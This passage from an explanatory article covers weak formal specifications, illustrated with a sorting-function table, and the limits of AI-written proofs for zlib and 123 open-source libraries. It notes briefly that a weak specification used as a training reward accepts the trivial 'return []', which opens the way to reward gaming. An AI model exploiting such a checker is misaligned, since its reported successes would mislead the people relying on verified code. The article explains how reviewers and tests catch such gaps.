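| (nothing else) | Always returns an empty list | [] |
| have the same length as the input | Returns that many zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| contain the same values as the input | Drops duplicates | [1, 3] |
| contain each value as often as the input does | Must sort correctly | [1, 3, 3] |

The last specification allows only one output for any list of numbers, but it doesn't require the function to be fast. A function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it, though a list of ten different numbers has more than 3.6 million orders.

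A weak specification is especially risky as a training reward. A checker using the first specification will always accept `return []`, which is also very easy to prove correct.

People don't seem to be very good at reviewing specifications. The assertions in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues were small specifications, and programmers accepted about half of the incorrect ones even though they could assume the function was correct. A reviewer can't assume the function is correct when a model writes the function, the specification and the proof.

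Reviewers can attack a specification, as FrontierCode's maintainers did with their criteria, by looking for an obviously wrong function that it allows. Anyone who tries a function that always returns an empty list will see what is missing from the first row. Ordinary tests also help, since `return []` fails on [3, 1, 3].

### Proofs about real software

In February 2026, a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect reports that the converted program passed the test suite and that the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura, 2026). An obvious requirement for such a library is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, but a program that compresses nothing and leaves every file unchanged would also meet it. A second requirement, such as conformity to a published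 file format, would rule out many such programs, and running this one on a few large files would immediately show that they don't get smaller.

Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced a much larger project in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it found bugs and had to patch them first. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

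The properties are narrower than full correctness. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as a position past the end of a list, and attackers often exploit such errors.

Within its limits, a proof like this covers far more than testing could. If the maximum size were 16 bytes, the proof would cover about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of that length alone. But it wouldn't cover a 17-byte input, or a program in which several threads use the library at once, where one thread might free memory that another is still reading. A program without memory errors can also give wrong answers. The earlier function that returns 0 as the largest number in [-3, -1] would pass a proof of memory safety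 because it never touches memory that it shouldn't.
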